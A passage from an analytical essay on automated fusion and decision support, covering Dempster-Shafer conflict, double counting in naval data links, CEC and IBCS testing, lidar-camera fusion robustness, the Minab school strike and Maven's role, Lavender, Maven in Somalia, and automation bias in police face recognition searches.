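| Dubois and Prade | 0.01 | 0.81 to "friendly jet or airliner", 0.09 to each pair that includes "missile" |

Dubois and Prade's rule is the most useful here because it preserves the sensors' agreement that the contact is probably harmless. Designers could also keep Dempster's rule and replace the labels "friendly jet" and "airliner" with a single label, "harmless". Both sensors then put 0.9 on "harmless" and 0.1 on "missile", and Dempster's rule gives about 0.99 for "harmless" and 0.01 for "missile". This seemingly technical change of labels reverses the rule's answer on whether the contact is a missile.

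Defenders of the rule reply that the example is misleading because each sensor assigns exactly zero to the other's top label, which rules that label out. If both sensors are right to rule out those labels, a missile is the only possibility left, and Bayes' rule would give the same result. The certainty disappears if each sensor assigns even a small mass to the other's top label. If each assigns 0.89 to its own top label, 0.01 to the other's and 0.10 to "missile", the combined mass on "missile" is only about 0.36.

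*DSmT*, which proposes a rival to Dempster's theory, criticises one such defence, by Haenni, for solving a modified example instead of the original. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) adds that the original example always gives the unlikely label a result of 1, however little mass both sources put on it. Replacing the zeros is still sensible in practice, because no sensor can justify calling an airliner impossible. But 0.36 is high for a label that each source rated at 0.10, so ignoring the conflict is unsafe even without the zeros.

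An obvious precaution is to withhold the combined label when *K* is high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this but objects that theory gives no way to decide beforehand how much conflict is too much. A newer proposal, *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025), assigns 0.4999 to each of two possibilities in one extreme case. This even split is much less alarming than false certainty, but two working sensors could also produce it if the object was hard for both to classify. Strong conflict may instead mean that one sensor is broken or that the reports concern two different aircraft. An operator who sees only the final percentages cannot tell these situations apart.

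### Sharing the result

A network can cause double counting by duplicating reports. Ship A sends a track to ship B, which combines it with its own radar data and sends the result back. If ship A's software treats this as a new observation, it counts its own report again. This loop can repeat every few seconds, so a target's label may seem to gain support even though no sensor has supplied new information.

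On Link 16, normally only the unit with the best data on a track reports it. This reduces duplication, but it also means a second ship may have the track on its screen without its own sensors having detected the aircraft, as may have happened on *Forrestal* in 1988.

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares data at an earlier stage. According to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, ships and aircraft exchange radar and IFF measurements, and a processor on each one combines the measurements it receives with its own. Software that receives the original measurements can avoid counting any of them twice. However, several ships working from the same measurements are likely to make the same mistake, just as human reviewers are when they rely on a single source.

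If a message does not list its sources, software can apply the idea behind covariance intersection to identity by raising each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Two reports, each with a ratio of 9 and equal weight, give √9 × √9, or 9, so the chance that the contact is hostile stays at 8 per cent. This prevents double counting of copies, but it also gives 8 per cent for two independent sensors, when the correct figure is 45 per cent. A crew using this method would be slower to recognise a real missile. Recording the source of each report is better because it lets the software treat copies and independent reports differently.

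### What a single symbol leaves out

The operator usually sees one symbol per track, with perhaps a label and a confidence score. Very different evidence can lie behind the same score. In each row below, software that multiplies likelihood ratios would show 45 per cent:

| Evidence behind the symbol | Chance that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| Two independent sensors reported "hostile" a few seconds ago | 45% |
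| One sensor's report arrived by two routes | 8% |
| One sensor gave strong evidence of a hostile contact (a ratio of 729) and another gave weaker evidence of a harmless one (1/9) | 45% if both work, 88% if the second is broken, 0.1% if the first is |
| Two independent sensors reported "hostile" ten minutes ago, and there is an even chance that the track has since swapped to another aircraft | 23% |

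In the third row, finding out which sensor is working would be worth a few seconds, but the symbol gives the operator no reason to check.

When reports stop, software keeps moving a track at the aircraft's last reported course and speed, so the age of the data is easy to miss. At 250 metres per second, the symbol moves 15 kilometres in a minute, even if the pilot turned round after the last report. When a network fails, as Link 16 did for *Gettysburg* on the evening it fired, information from other ships also stops arriving.

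When a new report arrives, a symbol may jump on the display, revealing that its old position was out of date. An outdated label may give no such sign because it can stay the same from one report to the next. Software has good reason to keep a label, since an aircraft does not change sides in flight, but each time two aircraft cross paths, the label could end up on the wrong track. On a map of fixed targets, information can be years old without any visible sign, as may have been true of the records behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

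A merged picture can be less accurate than the systems that supply it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes MedCOP, a display that combines information on medical units, supplies and treatment facilities. In tests, it did not show data from outside systems accurately, and users had to open those systems to get correct information. Units near the front also reported inconsistently, so headquarters had an incomplete picture. The Pentagon has since added more automatic data feeds. An air-defence picture can go wrong in the same ways, although MedCOP does not identify aircraft.

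### What tests of military fusion have measured

CEC has been fully in service since 2005, but there is little public evidence on its current versions. In a December 2023 test with the *Zumwalt* class of destroyers, equipment failed on a supporting unit that was supposed to share data. DOT&E writes that the test therefore missed one of its main aims, evaluating how well CEC distributes data. In March 2025, the cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Mustin* tracked targets together, but mechanical problems on the cruiser shortened the test. Maintenance and competing demands on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* prevented other tests that year.

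DOT&E therefore has too little data to judge whether CEC is effective on the *Zumwalt* and *Ford* classes or on ships with one recent version of Aegis. The Navy expects to finish these tests in fiscal year 2028. The lack of data is not evidence that CEC works badly, but its twenty years of service don't show how often it misidentifies aircraft.

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) addresses the isolation that left some Patriot batteries with little information in 2003. It connects Patriot and Sentinel radars, launchers and command posts, so that a crew can use tracks from other radars. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, reports 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, in a release republished in ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*,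 reports that soldiers used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a test on 2 October 2025.

These results show that IBCS can track and engage targets, but they are weak evidence about friendly fire. Even if the 32 tests were a random sample of real missions, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, and 32 tests are far too few to detect an error that rare. To measure that risk, testers would need to fly many friendly aircraft past the system, including some with broken transponders, and count how often it mislabels them.

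Simulation could supply those numbers if it is realistic. DOT&E reports that the Army conducted its 2023 test of linked air-defence systems almost entirely in simulation, with four simulated Patriot launchers. A new round of IBCS testing, with simulated threats, live aircraft and a missile flight, began in June 2025. Problems with the simulation tools then delayed DOT&E's assessment until at least early 2026. It will be classified, like the March 2023 assessment.

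A good identification result for one version of a system's software may not hold for the next. The F-35 fighter also relies heavily on fusion, and in the 2025 fiscal year testers filed 17 deficiency reports on a new version of its software, six of them in the most serious category. DOT&E found that many of the reports involved capabilities that had worked in earlier versions, though the reports cover combat software in general and not only fusion.

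DOT&E's public articles on CEC and IBCS give no rate of wrong identifications for either system, so outsiders cannot tell how much fusion has reduced the risk of friendly fire. Linking a battery to other radars should still help when the battery's own information is poor.

### Neural networks with a missing or faulty sensor

Researchers publish far more about fusion for self-driving cars. Many of these systems combine a camera with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network converts the data from each sensor into numbers on a shared overhead map of the surroundings, and another part of the network combines the numbers to detect objects. Because the network combines the data before labeling any objects, a person may have no separate labels from the camera and lidar to compare.

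*MambaFusion* (2026) tested how well a system detects objects when a sensor fails completely. During training, the researchers randomly withheld a sensor's data so that the network would learn to manage without it. The system kept 85.2 per cent of its usual detection score without a camera and 67.3 per cent without lidar. The paper concludes that the system preserves essential safety margins, but an average score only weakly supports that claim, because it does not show whether the missed objects were parked cars or pedestrians in the road.

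A faulty sensor that keeps sending data can be harder to handle than one that stops. The network can learn to recognise missing data, but a misaligned camera still produces a sharp, plausible picture. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies a recurring problem in which adding a corrupted sensor makes performance worse than using one robust sensor alone. Sensor faults and drifting calibration can lower the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points when the task is to label everything in a scene.

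The paper's remedy is to estimate each sensor's reliability from how much the sensors' data diverge, and to give unreliable camera data less weight. When sensors failed, its system lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a leading alternative. The method uses the disagreement that Dempster's rule discards. But divergence between two sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong, so such a method may need a third sensor or prior knowledge of which one is more likely to fail.

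Other researchers try to limit the damage in different ways:

- *SARFusion* (2026) chooses for each object whether to use the camera, the lidar or both. Fog may affect a whole scene, while a passing lorry hides only one car.
- *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for missing or corrupted data to an existing system, and reports large improvements over other shared-map designs.
- *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adapts the corrupted data before they reach the main network, which stays unchanged.

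A more complex combination of sensors is not always safer. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) compared its own radar-and-camera system with a rival, which did poorly when only the radar was working. The paper attributes this to the rival's complex fusion design.

These experiments used road scenes, so an air-defence network would need its own tests. *SARFusion* points out that many methods for coping with bad data focus on types of corruption that researchers defined in advance. An enemy can look for other types and can use several at once, for example by jamming a radar while using decoys to mislead an infrared camera. Even for road scenes, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) handles faults in the camera, the lidar or both, but leaves simultaneous corruption of several types to future work.

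## Outdated records, fast target lists and the Minab school strike

Years can pass before anyone rechecks a database entry for a building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed it as one of the Guard's facilities.

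Much of the public argument since then has been about whether AI chose the school, which the published accounts do not establish. They describe a classification that had been out of date for years, and that no one corrected as it passed through targeting software and several human reviews.

### How a building becomes a target

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, interviewed former military leaders, who said that the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, chosen well in advance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds details from the Los Angeles Times. Together they describe roughly these steps:

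1. Analysts enter the site in an intelligence database. The official one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand.
2. US Central Command adds the site to a list of possible targets that the military has built up over decades.
3. Staff may vet the target, which means checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate. This step is optional.
4. Military lawyers examine the list.
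5. A commander decides whether to strike the site and how urgently.
6. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the target again.

Vetting is the step meant to check whether the target record is accurate. A lawyer or commander who relies on that record is unlikely to notice that it is out of date. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target.

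The military also had software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers commonly asked for this comparison only after noticing something odd, so a reviewer who missed a change had no reason to request it.

The database was a known weakness. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies, and MARS, an automated replacement, is years behind schedule.

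The Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir, draws on records like these. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans for strikes. Albergotti writes that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, and that Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it.

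Accounts differ on how far Maven chose the targets in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to find points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a program that ranks sites already on a list could be said to "suggest" them. The Minab site was probably already on a list. The New Indian Express, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the site's old classification entered Maven, which then helped to combine the information and set priorities.

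### What the record missed

A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Livingstone (2026) reports this in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* and puts the school less than 100 yards from the base. The New Indian Express adds that the school had its own entrances and a playground and sports markings that had been visible for years.

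In 2019, at least one American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to record changes at the site, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up, and should have shown the wall, so their age is only part of the explanation. A wall on a military base does not look suspicious unless the reviewer compares the picture with an earlier one or wonders why somebody built it. The playground would have been a clearer sign of a school, if the reviewers' images were recent and sharp enough to show it.

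Reviewers may also have checked the site as a whole instead of each building. The naval base was still there, and American forces struck it at about the same time. A reviewer who asked whether the site was still a Guard base could have correctly answered yes and still approved a building that no longer belonged to the base. Accounts of the inquiry do not specify whether staff reviewed the school as a separate target or as part of the compound.

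The number of dead remains uncertain. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, also gives at least 156, though both figures may come from the same count. Bloomberg counts 123 children among more than 150 dead. Livingstone reported at least 168 dead in March, Klare more than 170, and Lawfare at least 175. The prosecutor's figure comes with a published breakdown, but the prosecutor is an official of a government at war with the United States.

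### Old data, hurried staff or software

The first explanations attributed the strike to human error. On 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for the target lists.

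Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A program that ran such searches might well have prevented the strike. But Central Command already had Maven, which included a language model, and no warning stopped the strike. His argument is a good reason to build such a check, but it offers little evidence about how staff used the software they had.

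In September, Bloomberg published officials' accounts of an internal Pentagon inquiry that began in March. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the Bloomberg report, the investigators found that faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI contributed to the strike, in which two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. The officials also described cuts to civilian protection staff.

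These later findings do not contradict the earlier ones, since people could have left the record wrong and then trusted software to find the error. The causes differ in how likely it is that removing one of them would have saved the school:

| Failure | Would the strike probably have gone ahead without it? |
|---|---|
| The database listed the school as a military site | No. Once identified as a school, it should have come off the target list |
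| The 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the database | Probably not, if someone had read the note and acted on it |
| Staff had only days to finish the list | Perhaps. Earlier reviews, with more time, had missed the change too |
| Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one | Perhaps. Ten people could not have examined more than 1,000 targets closely |
| Some staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence | Perhaps. It depends on whether they would otherwise have checked |

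The old classification matters most because it came first and every later approval depended on it. The New Indian Express reports that the intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders who reviewed the site remained highly confident in it. Their approvals added little evidence beyond the record itself. The 2019 note was separate evidence because its analyst had looked at the site and reached a different conclusion.

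The civilian-harm team might have added a different kind of check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, started in 2022 and ended by the Trump administration in 2025, that called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be right in general, but at Minab the team would have had to pick the school from a very long list. A full team of ten would have had more than 100 targets each, and the one person who remained did not review the school.

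*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. This fits the known sequence of events, but it is hard to say how much the software amplified the failures in this case. A planner working from a paper folder could have approved the same target. Maven's clearest effect was to let planners process more targets.

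All of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Los Angeles Times' account of the unlinked databases may be a reprinted Bloomberg article rather than separate confirmation, because The Decoder's summary of it mentions an intelligence agency's response to questions from Bloomberg.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although officials described it as nearly complete. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require it to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not declaring the report complete. On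 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian digest of an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes as undisclosed.

In the meantime, a UN-backed mission published a report finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The finding concerns the legality of the attacks and does not establish which review failed or what Maven contributed.

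### Waiting for a warning

According to Hindustan Times, officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If those staff approved the school as a target because no flag appeared, they made an omission error. It would count as an omission even though firing a missile is an action, because they would have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

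If Maven displayed the building as a military site and staff accepted that label instead of checking it themselves, they also made a commission error. One approval can involve both kinds of error, for example when a reviewer accepts a label partly because no warning accompanies it.

The lack of a warning is evidence that a target record is current only if the software checks for outdated records. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are out of date. If the software flags nine of them and no good records, one of the 991 unflagged records is wrong, or about 0.1 per cent. If the software does not check, all ten remain among 1,000 unflagged records, or 1 per cent. Staff who wrongly assume that the software makes this check will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, and the display will not show that the check is missing.

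They might still have suspected a problem if Maven flagged none of the 1,000 targets as outdated, because given the age of the data in MIDB, a list that long should have had some warnings. The published accounts do not report whether Maven gave warnings about other sites.

Palantir said in a statement reported by Hindustan Times that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. This is compatible with what the officials said, because Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while staff relied on it for something Palantir did not think it was supposed to do. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that such a check was feasible but not that Palantir had promised one before.

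Whether this was automation bias depends on the person. Jovchevski and colleagues' test requires that the person could have obtained contrary evidence. An imagery analyst could have called up a recent picture of the playground or searched for the school online, if there was time. An analyst who skipped these checks because they were sure Maven would have noticed the school showed weak automation bias. A commander who saw only a finished folder was probably misinformed. An analyst who would have trusted the old database with or without Maven made an ordinary mistake, like the reviewers who had approved the site in earlier years. Officials say the inquiry found that some personnel relied too much on AI, but press accounts do not link this finding to the people who approved this target.

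### A thousand targets in a day

If one person had reviewed the first 1,000 targets during the day US forces struck them, without sleeping, each target would have received about 86 seconds. This figure does not measure how long anyone spent on the school.

More than one person reviewed the targets, and most of the reviewing took place before the first missile was launched. The New Indian Express reports that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. If 20 reviewers worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have 720 hours between them, or about 43 minutes per target. If each target needed four successive reviews from this group, each review could take about 11 minutes. Nobody has published the real numbers, and doubling the staff or the days would double these times.

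An average also hides how much the targets differed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says that hundreds of locations were added to the lists in the weeks before the attack, while officials had been developing others for years. Reviewers with little time would reasonably focus on the new entries, and an old entry that had passed several reviews would seem reliable. The Minab record may have received less attention because it was old.

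A reviewer can compare two satellite pictures in eleven minutes, but that time is of little use if the reviewer spends it rereading a summary of the old record. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier reviews of the school, done without the pressure of an imminent war, also missed the error. The rush probably removed a last chance to catch an existing mistake.

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a report it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that when one system combines several analyses into a single output, people who used to make a series of judgments may be left only to approve or reject the result. The ICRC adds that time pressure can prevent a thorough look at information from other sources. It also acknowledges that such systems can quickly analyse more information about possible harm to civilians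 than people could alone.

Striking faster leads to more mistakes per day even if the reviews are no worse. If 1 per cent of records are wrong and nobody catches them, a force that strikes 100 targets in a day hits one wrong site, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten. Over a whole war, the number of mistakes rises only if the force strikes more targets in total. But a slower campaign gives commanders time to learn from the first mistake. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. By then, the opening assault was well under way, and other outdated records could have led to strikes on other wrong buildings.

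### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about review time concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of his six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10 per cent of Lavender's marks were wrong.

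If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That figure is not an estimate of mistaken killings, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The error rate could also have changed whenever officers raised or lowered the score needed to mark someone.

What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the program has marked a woman. If one in twenty of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, the check would catch 185 errors and miss 3,515. Spending five minutes on the same check would catch no more. To find the others, the officers would have to ask why the program had marked each man and look for evidence it had not already used.

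The army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but the directives don't show whether officers followed them, and Abraham's sources were describing what officers did.

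Later reporting supports part of his account. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that Lavender gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the army's description of it as just a database. The Post also reported that, at the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence to support the program's predictions, down from two. Neither point confirms the 20-second figure, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt. That figure is best treated as testimony about some officers in one period of the war, not as the army's average.

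### Somalia before and after Maven

If faster targeting with AI endangers civilians, the effect might show up in casualty records. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for it in Somalia, using data from Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes. Maven arrived at Baledogle, a base used by US special forces, in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

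| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

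The share of harmful strikes could easily have risen by chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and more than one in five of 153 is at least 31. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in four.

The rules also changed before Maven arrived. In 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role. US strikes surged from April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. Shabibi's "before" period therefore falls partly under the strict rules, while the "after" period falls entirely under the loose ones. This comparison would probably have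 shown more strikes and more deaths even if Maven had no effect.

The casualty figures are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from hundreds of attacks in Somalia over more than a decade. Airwars' minimum is more credible, given the number of separate reports of harm. But journalists and campaigners paid closer attention to Somalia as strikes increased, so Airwars may have heard about a larger share of the later deaths.

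The study therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from those of other factors, which Shabibi acknowledges contributed. He writes that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish across many cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), his version in The Intercept, has a headline that gives the order of events accurately but implies that AI caused the rise. He is on firmer ground in his narrower conclusion that there is no evidence AI reduced harm. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it would need the same missing records to prove this. Early Maven models performed poorly in unfamiliar terrain, though this may not have mattered much in Somalia because engineers had trained them on footage from there.

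A more convincing study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. A second country with the same rule changes but without Maven could also serve as a comparison. Both designs would require the Pentagon to disclose where and when it used the software.

It has occasionally done so for particular attacks. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether the software had identified the wrong target or whether people had accepted the risk of killing someone near the right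 one.

During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a person wrongly decided that the men inside were enemies.

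## Face recognition searches and the witnesses who confirm them

Police also use recognition software to find people they had no reason to suspect. A detective with a picture of an unknown thief can use the software to compare the picture with millions of photographs. An officer and sometimes a witness then judge whether the software found the right person, but they see that person's face only because the software selected it.

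### How a one-to-many search works

The simplest kind of face recognition compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. In a one-to-many search, software compares one picture, called the probe, with a collection of pictures, called the gallery. Grother (2026), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software, describes the steps in *Face Recognition*.

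1. The software finds the face in the probe and aligns it.
2. A neural network converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person.
3. The software compares this vector with the vector of every face in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It ranks the scores and returns either a fixed number of candidates, such as the top eight, or only those whose scores reach a threshold.

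A search that returns a fixed-length list always produces candidates, even if the offender is not in the gallery. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that case at 100 per cent. If the offender is in the gallery for half of a police force's searches, the top candidate will be innocent in at least the other half, however good the software is.

A threshold allows the software to return nobody, but a large gallery gives it more chances to make a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* treats a search as *N* separate comparisons, one for each person in the gallery. If *f* is the chance that pictures of two different people reach the threshold, then for an offender who is not in the gallery:

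*expected number of false matches = N × f*

*chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ*

With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 10 million, the software returns about 10 false matches per search, and almost every search returns at least one. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000, the rate would have to be about one in 10 billion. A significant minority of algorithms do not compare the photo with each gallery entry separately, so NIST has to measure their false matches directly.

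NIST warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores are not probabilities. One developer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000.

### Good photographs and bad ones

Searches can be very accurate with good photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's undated page on NIST's tests, gives results for police mugshots and a gallery of 12 million. The best algorithm missed the right person in 0.12 per cent of searches. At the same threshold, it produced a false match in 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery, which implies about one false match in 4 billion comparisons. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests, although a ranking does not show how many errors an algorithm makes.

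Grother writes that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the gallery includes the person, their photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of adequate quality. He added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million and searched with later pictures of himself. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score, even when the search picture showed his head turned 90 degrees from the camera.

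Crime scene pictures often fail the last of his conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A poor picture can make the software miss the right person, and Grother shows that it can also produce a false match. When a face measures only 32 by 24 pixels, the software can give a high score to a different person. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera.

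NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 per cent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score no better than those of false matches. A person then had to decide, so human judgment matters most when the image is hardest to judge.

### Differences between groups

An algorithm that is accurate overall may still make many more errors for some groups. NIST searched for people who were not in its gallery and compared false positive rates by sex and region of birth. In one example, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

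The gallery's makeup explains only a small part of the larger gap. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so the software had about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. It held only 10,675 West African women, yet NIST also gives an example in which their false positive rate was 19 times that of European women.

A large ratio between two groups' false positive rates matters less if both rates are tiny, but sometimes they aren't. Grother shows an algorithm with a threshold nominally set for one false positive in 500 searches. The rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so a police force that chooses it based on an average rate may not notice how often the software misidentifies a particular group. The gap between groups can vary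 greatly by algorithm, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences in the latest tests.

### How a wrong match gains support

An officer who sees a resemblance between the offender and the software's top candidate has learned little, because the search selects for resemblance. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 looks enough like the offender to convince the officer. If a neighbour's tip led to someone who did, the resemblance would be strong evidence. But a gallery of 10 million contains about 1,000 such people, and the software is designed to find them. The officer will usually see a resemblance whether or not the offender is in the gallery.

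Seeing the software's verdict first also affects the officer's judgment. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled on screen as the same person, different people or unresolved. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes a similar experiment in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60 per cent of pairs, wrong on 20 per cent and undecided on the rest. People tended to follow the labels even when told to ignore them.

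The same paper found that people relied on the machine more under time pressure. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm also influenced people more when the faces wore masks. An officer with a picture of a masked suspect may therefore rely more on the software even though it has less of the face to work with.

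People also overrule software that is right. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the real output of a system that judged every pair of faces correctly. Only 10 per cent of the pairs showed different people. Participants could have scored 100 per cent by following the system, but none did. They were equally accurate whether they saw its similarity score or only its decision. With only the decision, they were more likely to call a pair a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

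Telling those participants to distrust the machine would probably have made them less accurate. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired or untrained. But he thinks people may be better at ruling out a match by finding a small feature that appears in only one picture. An officer may therefore contribute more by looking for differences between the two faces than by judging whether they look alike.

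The officer may next show the candidate's photograph to a witness, usually among photographs of other people. Even an innocent candidate was selected for looking like the offender, so this photograph may fit the witness's memory better than the others do, and a sincere witness can pick the wrong person. The officer and the witness then both agree with the search result, but both were judging a candidate the search had selected.

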